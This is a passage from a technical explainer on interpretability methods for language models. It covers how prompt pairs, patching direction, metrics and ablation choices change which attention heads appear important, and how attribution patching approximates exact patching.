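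The circuit also led to a prediction about sentences outside the original set. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence to be completed. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues noted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also noted that the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" in these examples, which their analysis had not covered.

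## How do the prompt pair, the direction and the metric change the result?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching activations from sentences with three unrelated names into ordinary IOI sentences and measuring the logit difference. A different prompt pair, direction or metric can yield a different list of heads for the same model and task.

### What a prompt pair can reveal

Patching can only reveal heads whose output differs between the two runs, so the prompt pair determines which heads can have an effect at all. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names in the standard IOI sentence, each of which picks out something different:

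| Names, in order (clean: John, Mary, John) | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Who the people are | Where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is repeated | The name of the indirect object and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name is repeated | What depends on there being a repeated name |
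| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, with no repeat | All the relevant components |

Suppose a head's output encodes only that the first name is repeated. With "John, Mary, Mary" as the corrupted prompt, the output changes, because the second name is now repeated instead. With "Mary, John, Mary", the first name is still repeated, so the output stays the same. The head's patching effect is then exactly 0, even if the model can't do the task without that head.

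In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the altered input largely defines the task. If that input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is different from producing the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes while exploring, to narrow down what each component responds to, and broad changes to confirm a finished hypothesis. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the heads separately for each type of corruption and assigns each ranking to a different role in the reasoning.

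Sometimes the clean prompt lacks the feature being studied. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines what models do when examples in a prompt contradict one another. If a researcher patches a head that encodes the contradiction with its output from a prompt without one, later heads no longer have a contradiction to resolve. The answer improves, and the patched head can be mistaken for one that resolves contradictions. The paper therefore uses direct logit attribution instead.

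### The same task under three corruptions

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of corruption matters on IOI. They denoised each head of GPT-2 small at all positions, using the 500 prompts and the threshold of two standard deviations mentioned earlier. In one version, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary". In another, they added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the second "John", with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. In a third, they kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with random ones.

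| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the second "John" | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
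| | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names become random names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

Every detected head belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues found, but corrupting the second "John", by either method, misses at least two of the three Name Movers. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit also requires path patching and a lot of manual inspection. Replacing the first two names finds all three Name Movers but none of the S-Inhibition Heads.

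The results differ because of which names the prompts in each pair share. If only the second "John" changes, the Name Movers have the same two names to copy in both runs, and their outputs differ only because they attend to different ones. If the first two names change, "Mary" does not appear in the corrupted prompt, and the Name Movers' clean outputs can supply it. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head can change where the Name Movers attend, but they still can't copy a name that isn't in the prompt. So heads 9.6 and 10.0 go undetected in the first experiment partly because of the prompts and partly because the researchers patched one head at a time.

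### Why noise is a risky corruption

Under noise, head 0.10 appears harmful when measured by either probability or KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda examined the head's attention pattern and found that it largely stops attending to the first "John" under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vector directly.

Zhang and Nanda also found that the Name Movers' average attention weight on "Mary" fell from 0.58 to 0.26 under noise, with 0.21 on the first "John". That alone is weak evidence of abnormal behaviour, because a Name Mover might split its attention whenever it lacks information about which name to avoid. A second test gives stronger evidence. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition Heads brought the scaled logit difference to 1.04 after a name swap, which is full recovery, but only to 0.49 under noise. Zhang and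 Nanda suspect that noise sends further corrupted information to the Name Movers, which the S-Inhibition Heads can't correct. They call their evidence tentative.

The problem also occurs outside IOI. In the *greater-than* task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Using logit difference on 300 prompts, Zhang and Nanda detected five heads when they replaced the year and eight when they added noise, with only three in common. Earlier studies using more detailed methods had found four of the five heads detected by replacing the year.

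Noise exaggerates effects only in some cases. For MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual recall, it produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping the subject did. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping produced a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still recover the right answer.

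Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens where possible, and adding noise only where no suitable replacement exists or the tokens don't line up. Another option is to leave out prompts where swapping doesn't work. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies several ways of corrupting text, but uses patching only with those that keep the number of tokens the same.

Even when both prompts are natural, the patched run mixes their activations and may not correspond to any real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations of some kind lie within a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found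 this kind of departure in three methods that edit the residual stream. It is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can make the result misleading if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations. They did not measure single-head patching, but it also combines one part of a clean run with the rest of a corrupted one, so keeping the prompts similar should reduce these effects.

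### Denoising, noising and logic gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between the two directions with two imaginary circuits. Components A and B feed into C, which determines the answer. In an AND circuit, C needs both inputs to be clean. In an OR circuit, either is enough. With 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted:

| State | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
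| Only A clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B clean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Denoising A moves the circuit from "corrupted run" to "only A clean", which corrects the OR circuit's answer but not the AND circuit's. Noising A moves the circuit from "clean run" to "only B clean", which breaks the AND circuit but not the OR circuit. Patching B has the same effects. Single-component denoising therefore misses both inputs of an AND circuit, and single-component noising misses both inputs of an OR circuit.

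Real heads have partial effects. Let $f(a, b)$ be the scaled logit difference when A is in state $a$ and the rest of the model receives its input from state $b$. Then

$$\text{denoising effect} = f(1,0) - f(0,0), \qquad \text{noising effect} = f(1,1) - f(0,1)$$

and subtracting the first from the second gives

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This difference has the same form as the interaction that Kadu and colleagues measured between two heads. It is 1 for an AND circuit, −1 for an OR circuit and 0 if the contributions simply add up. The head in the earlier made-up example scored 0.5 under denoising and about 0.17 under noising, so its difference is about −0.33. That head is partly like an input to an OR gate, because other components can do some of its work in the clean run.

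The formulas also show that "sufficient" and "necessary" apply only to a given prompt pair. Denoising tests whether A is sufficient when everything else comes from the corrupted prompt, and noising tests whether A is necessary when everything else comes from the clean one. If both IOI prompts call for a name, the components that make the model output a name work normally throughout. A head that is sufficient to turn "John" into "Mary" is sufficient only when those components also work.

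Sufficiency also doesn't imply that the model normally relies on the component. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), supplying clean keys and values to the second attention layer of a small model fully restored its accuracy at copying a token. The paper concludes that this layer can do the task but isn't needed for it, because the first attention layer has already written the answer to the residual stream.

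### The "Nobel Peace Prize" example

The order of the components also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

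Noising the head, the neuron or the vector for either word breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. In denoising, only restoring the neuron brings the behaviour back. Restoring the head alone supplies "Nobel" but leaves a random word where "Peace" should be. Restoring the neuron works because its saved output comes from a run in which the head and both words were clean.

A different corruption would change this result. If only "Nobel" becomes a random word, "Peace" is the same in both runs, and denoising the head alone restores "Prize". In path patching, denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer. With noising, the researcher corrupts everything the circuit doesn't need, and the path from the head to the neuron must stay clean too. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit,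 while noising finds the full circuit.

### Do real models contain such gates?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. They prove that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. They also note that most automatic circuit-finding methods use only noising.

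They ran both noising and denoising on GPT-2 small and classified each connection between components as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check these labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. On IOI, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, such as two heads that can substitute for each other, while AND gates typically joined heads with different roles.

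This supports running both directions, although the sorting depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections are mislabelled as AND, so Chen and colleagues matched the two circuits in size. The circuit found using both directions reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the one found by noising alone, but it was more complete, because removing it from the model damaged performance more.

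Patching several components together can also reveal interactions between them. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects, respectively. So a peak from a window of layers reflects their combined effect and may not appear when any single layer is restored.

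### What each metric measures

Researchers mostly choose between logit difference, the probability of the right answer, accuracy and *KL divergence*. The last of these compares the model's whole output with its output in the clean run:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\, \log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary and $P$ is the distribution in the run being scored. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

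Different metrics can give conflicting results for the same patch. Suppose a model has only three possible answers, "Mary", "John" and "them". Their logits are 15, 12 and 14 in the clean run and 12, 15 and 14 in the corrupted run. A patch to the corrupted run lowers only the "John" logit, from 15 to 9, so the logits become 12, 9 and 14.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
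| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 3 | −3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Top answer | "Mary" | "John" | "them" | 0 |

The model now favours "them", and the logit of "Mary" hasn't moved, even though the patch has completely restored the behaviour as measured by the logit difference. The logit difference accurately measures preference between two names, but it contains no information about other answers.

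A different weakness of probability is that the same change in a logit can have a large or small effect on it, depending on the starting value. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.03, raising its logit by 2 brings the probability to 0.19, a gain of 0.16. Lowering the logit by 2 brings it to 0.004, a loss of only 0.026. A head that lowers the right answer's logit would therefore look much less important than one that raises it by the same amount.

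Head 11.10 goes undetected in one row of Zhang and Nanda's results because probability cannot fall below zero. After the name swap, the average probability of "Mary" was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, and a head counted as harmful if its effect was more than two standard deviations below the mean, or below −0.027. A head therefore had to remove nearly all the remaining probability to count, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and the two negative heads could no longer be detected using probability, but they could still be detected using logit difference.

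Measuring probability can also make heads whose effects simply add look like a logic gate. If two heads each add 2 to a logit, each changes the logit difference by the same amount whichever is patched first, but the change in probability depends on the order. A gap between denoising and noising scores may therefore come from the metric rather than the circuit.

Accuracy is coarser still, because it changes only when the top answer does. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on copying the end of a repeated list of words, where its accuracy was 99.5%, and on addition, where it was 0%. Removing a head can't reduce an accuracy of 0%, and when accuracy is near 100%, removing a head may make the model less confident without changing its answers. Huang instead used the log probability of the right answer, which still varied on both tasks. Heimersheim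 and Nanda consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

KL divergence works for tasks without a single wrong answer to compare against. It registers any departure from the clean output, but that includes changes that have nothing to do with the task. It can also become infinite when the computer rounds tiny probabilities down to zero, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports for one model.

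*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checked the scores of 32,477 connections in GPT-2 small on IOI. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the scores were either off by more than 10% or negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence. In one 16-bit format, the share was 81.4%. Most of the affected scores are tiny because most connections matter little, and the 32-bit errors did not change the list of the top 1,000 connections.

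Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run. They also advise checking the individual logits, which would expose the problem in the "them" example.

Researchers also have to decide whether a circuit should include heads that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues point out that some circuit studies look for components that improve performance, while others look for any component with a strong effect in either direction. Their benchmark scores the two goals separately. Because head 10.7 hurts performance, including it is an error under the first goal, but it is an essential part of the circuit under the second.

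### What to put in place of a removed head

In ablation, the choice of replacement affects the result, just as the choice of corrupted prompt does in patching. A head's output on prompt $x$ can be written as $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over a dataset and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt in the dataset, mean ablation has no effect, however much the model depends on that vector.

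How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated individual units, rather than whole heads, in seven models. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models, where average activations were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations often weren't. Much of the early evidence about ablation comes from GPT-2, so the choice may matter less in newer models. For example, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on a set of maths problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

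An average can also fall outside the natural range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compared the average output of each of two Name Movers with its outputs on matched pairs of prompts. The average was outside the natural range on 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the head carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the insertion of misleading information, which may make later layers treat the prompt as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the head contributes. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the head's output with the constant vector that does the least damage:

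$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the head's output set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them, for example as KL divergence. Gradient descent, starting from the head's mean output, finds the constant $a^{*}$ that minimizes the average $L$ over prompts. No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average. This holds for a random replacement because its expected $L$ is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the lowest value.

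They compared the methods on IOI, using the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. As a reference they used *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with random, distinct names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
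| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample (another IOI sentence) | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. If Li and Janson are right, most of the effect that researchers measure with zero ablation is spoofing. The agreement between optimal and counterfactual ablation also supports using matched prompts, which require no training. But optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can't detect a head that always writes the same vector, because the best constant is then that vector.

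The choice of ablation method also affects judgements about whole circuits. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, an automatic search found circuits that were smaller than Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit and had 84–85% less error. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error, so by that standard the hand-built circuit was close to the best available.

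### What researchers do now

Recent work has mostly kept the early advice on prompts and metrics. Mueller and colleagues pair every prompt in their benchmark with a fixed altered input and use the logit difference, citing Zhang and Nanda. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that uses the same fixed inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses the logit difference by default and reports negative scores instead of setting them to zero. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies denoising and the logit difference to attention heads in models that process images.

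One exception is *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), which scores heads by the change in the right answer's probability. It takes each head's average output on clean prompts and patches it into runs on corrupted prompts, where the examples have the relationship between question and answer broken. As Zhang and Nanda warn, if the right answer's probability starts near zero, this score can reveal heads that raise it but hardly any that lower it.

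Neither direction has become standard. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default but also offers denoising. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still describes noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, and notes that the corruption method can change which circuit a researcher finds.

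Zero ablation also remains common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for the main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation, while acknowledging that zero is an arbitrary value. *Thinking Sparks!* prefers zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tested often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. It therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that performance depends on the heads' complete output. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses mean ablation first and zero ablation as a check, and finds that zero ablation gives more variable scores for how well the selected heads work alone.

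The newer papers add cautions about natural-looking patches, numerical errors and the code. Huang found a program that was meant to zero one head but did so after $W_O$ had mixed the heads' outputs, so it erased a slice of the whole layer's output instead. The resulting scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

### What to look for in a reported result

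A reader needs the following details to interpret a claim that a particular head matters:

- Both prompts in full, including which tokens differ and whether the correct answer changes.
- The direction of patching, or the exact replacement if the researchers used ablation. A mean also depends on the dataset behind it.
- The part of the head that they replaced, at which positions, and whether they did so before $W_O$.
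- The metric and the clean and corrupted scores. An effect of 0.5 means little if the two runs barely differ, and the individual logits show whether the right answer gained or the wrong one lost.
- The number of prompts and the threshold for counting a head. Scores should come from different prompts than the ones used to select the heads.
- Results for comparison heads and comparison prompts.

Wessel ran two controls. In the first, Wessel patched the same heads with activations from a prompt that followed the same rule but contained different tokens, to see whether the effect depended on the specific tokens. In the second, Wessel patched the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit.

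Huang's experiment also shows why a comparison task matters. Removing the five highest-scoring heads lowered the log-probability of the right word on new copying prompts by an average of 0.412 per head, compared with 0.029 for random heads. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect. But removing the top five also hurt performance on addition. The extra damage to copying, relative to addition, was not clearly greater than for random heads ($p = 0.078$), and a larger run gave weaker evidence ($p = 0.274$). The experiment therefore showed that the heads affected copying but did not establish that they were specific to it.

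## How is patching done in models with thousands of heads?

Patching every head takes 144 runs per prompt pair in GPT-2 small and 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B, where each run also requires hundreds of times as much compute. For 200 prompt pairs, the larger model needs just over a million runs. Patching individual neurons at individual positions would take far more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, another model with 70 billion parameters. In large models, researchers therefore tend to estimate all the effects first, then run actual patches on only the most promising components.

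### One gradient in place of thousands of runs

The usual estimate is *attribution patching*, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. Let $m(a)$ be the logit difference in the corrupted run when the researcher sets one head's output to $a$. Write $a_r$ for the head's corrupted output, $a_c$ for its clean output and $\delta$ for $a_c - a_r$. Exact patching measures $m(a_c) - m(a_r)$, which a Taylor expansion splits into terms:

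$$m(a_c) - m(a_r) = \delta \cdot \nabla m(a_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ lists how fast the logit difference changes with each number in the head's output. The matrix $H$ describes how those rates themselves change. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = (a_c - a_r) \cdot \nabla m(a_r)$$

This assumes that the logit difference keeps changing at its initial rate as the head's output goes from corrupted to clean. In the earlier made-up example, the patch changed the head's mixed values by (0.7, −0.7). If the gradient with respect to those values is (2, −2), the estimated increase in the logit difference is 2.8, compared with 3 from the exact patch.

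The researcher needs a forward pass on each prompt, to save the activations, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt. The backward pass is the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust a model. It works back through the layers from the output, so it gives the gradient for every head at every position at once. After that, each estimate is a single dot product. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole sweep takes roughly the compute of four forward passes per prompt pair, however many heads there are.

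Nanda calculates that, for GPT-2 XL, attribution patching is 30,000 times faster than patching each of 1,200 heads at each of 100 positions. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher can first patch each head at all positions at once, then patch only the important heads position by position.

The gradient passes through all the later layers, so attribution patching estimates a head's total effect. The direction of the estimated patch depends on which run supplies the gradient. Nanda takes the gradient from the corrupted run and so estimates denoising, while Kramár and colleagues take it from the clean run and estimate noising.

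### Two ways to miss an important head

A straight line is a poor approximation where the model's response bends sharply, and the softmax in an attention head does exactly that. Suppose a Name Mover divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and the logit difference is $6w - 3$, where $w$ is its weight on "Mary". With only two positions, the softmax reduces to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

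where $s$ is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". In the corrupted run $s$ is −8, so $w$ is about 0.0003 and the logit difference is almost −3. Patching in the clean query raises $s$ to 8 and $w$ to 0.9997, and the logit difference rises by 6.00.

Attribution patching estimates this by multiplying the change in $s$, which is 16, by the gradient at the starting point. The gradient is $6w(1-w)$, or 0.002, so the estimate is 0.03. This is close to zero, even though the head's query completely reverses the answer. The softmax is *saturated*, so small changes in the score hardly move the weight. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 8 in this example.

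Taking the gradient from the clean run wouldn't help, because the softmax is just as flat at $s = 8$. The estimate can also be far too large if the softmax is flat at only one end. Going from $s = 0$ to $s = 8$ raises the logit difference by 3.00, but the gradient estimate is 12.

The second problem arises when a head's direct effect and its effect through later heads have opposite signs. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference and subtracts 1.8 through a later head, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10% too large for the indirect effect, the total estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect. With a 15% error, the estimate would be −0.07, which has the wrong sign.

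### Repairs and their costs

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, has a separate fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and applies the straight-line approximation only to the steps after that. In the softmax example, multiplying the true change in $w$ by a gradient of 6 gives the full effect of 6.00. Recomputing the attention weights for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

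AtP\* handles cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. It then averages the absolute values, so the score loses its sign. In the example with 2.0 and −1.98, blocking the later head's layer leaves only the direct effect of 2.0, so the earlier head no longer looks negligible. On one task in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement on attention components came from the query and key fix.

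That fix doesn't cover every saturated softmax. If a researcher patches the output of an S-Inhibition Head, the change reaches the Name Mover's softmax through the residual stream, and AtP\* still approximates that step with a gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the response of later layers is the main source of error. When they corrected estimates for neurons using only the curvature at the patched neuron, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

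*Integrated gradients* deals with curvature anywhere along the way by averaging the gradient over the whole path from $a_r$ to $a_c$:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla m(a_r + t\delta)\, dt$$

The estimate is exact if the integral is computed exactly, but in practice the researcher approximates the integral from the gradient at a handful of points. In the softmax example, ten evenly spaced points are enough to give 6.00.

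Zhang and Wang instead add the second term of the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which they can compute without writing out the matrix $H$. When one step is too coarse, they split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. In the softmax example, a single correction raises the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.29, while five steps bring it to 5.69.

They compared the methods with exact patching on the five components with the largest true effects. The errors are percentages of the range of true effects:

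| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | Not run |

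The correction works well on IOI in three of these models, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, where Zhang and Wang replaced a token with a random one, no method reduces the error much below 40%.

One of the heads that attribution patching missed in GPT-2 was head 4.11, which Wang and colleagues had classified as a Previous Token Head. It ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score to flag components whose estimates may be unreliable. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that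 large.

These corrections may not be worth running on a single head. By Zhang and Wang's count, one correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and the reliability score requires the same second-order term. Exact patching takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Integrated gradients also takes a lot of compute when computed head by head. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

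Relevance patching (RelP), like attribution patching, needs little computation. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient with coefficients from an older technique for explaining image classifiers and other networks. In effect, they run a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the number layer normalisation divides by. On 100 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching of MLP outputs rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

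Because RelP treats attention weights as constants, it passes no credit back through queries and keys. Its score for the query in the softmax example is therefore zero, and a head that matters only because it changes where later heads attend would also score zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' test was unlikely to expose this problem, because the two names in their prompts trade places, which leaves the position of the answer unchanged.

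A more direct option is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, most neurons' estimates are off in the same direction. They measured a small representative sample of neurons, took the median error and shifted all the other estimates by it. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the highest-scoring neurons exactly.

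One method for attention heads learns each head's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's average over later ones. This cut the error by 75–79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of them. Where the correction helped, it was projected to save computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, and it did not reliably improve the list of the ten most important heads. For someone who only wants that list, patching the top candidates exactly is still simpler.

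### How well do estimates agree with exact patches?

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison for single heads. They scored all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B both ways on a task of completing patterns such as AAABAAA. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of .983 but a rank correlation of only .60.

Both figures can be right because the Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few heads with large effects, while the rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including thousands whose effects are so close to zero that a tiny error reorders them. The two methods agreed well on the top-ranked heads, sharing 95% of the top 20, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150. Pinier and colleagues therefore used attribution patching to select heads in 16 other models, though they noted that they had checked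 it in only one model.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, show how risky that step can be. They altered the written instruction given to two models that control robots and patched each layer's attention output (all of its heads together).

| Model | What was patched | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Single heads | .983 | .60 |
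| GR00T N1.7 | Attention layers | .946 | .972 |
| π0.5 | Attention layers | .089 | .097 |

In π0.5, the estimates from attribution patching were essentially unrelated to the true effects. The worst errors occurred when the researchers reversed a direction in the prompt, such as changing "left" to "right". In four layers, attribution patching gave an effect of about zero or slightly above, while exact patching found a clearly negative one. Leaving out the prompts with reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to .251.

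Nanda warned that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. A layer's combined output is between the two in size, which may be part of the explanation. But the same kind of patch worked in GR00T N1.7, so size can't be the only factor, and there seems to be no way to tell in advance whether the patch will work in a given model.

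### Searching for connections automatically

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, one set of receivers at a time. Automated methods search over *edges*, the connections from each component to each later one. GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges, because a head can receive another head's output separately through its queries, keys and values.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts with all the edges and tests them one at a time. It patches each edge with its value from the corrupted prompt and removes the edge permanently if the metric stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's. The remaining edges form the circuit. Each test requires a run of the model, so the search is slow, and the result can depend on the order of the tests.

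*Edge attribution patching*, or EAP, scores all the edges from the same three passes as attribution patching. A receiver's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes that input by the change in $u$'s output. The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{effect}}(u \to v) = \left(o_u^{\text{corrupted}} - o_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} m$$

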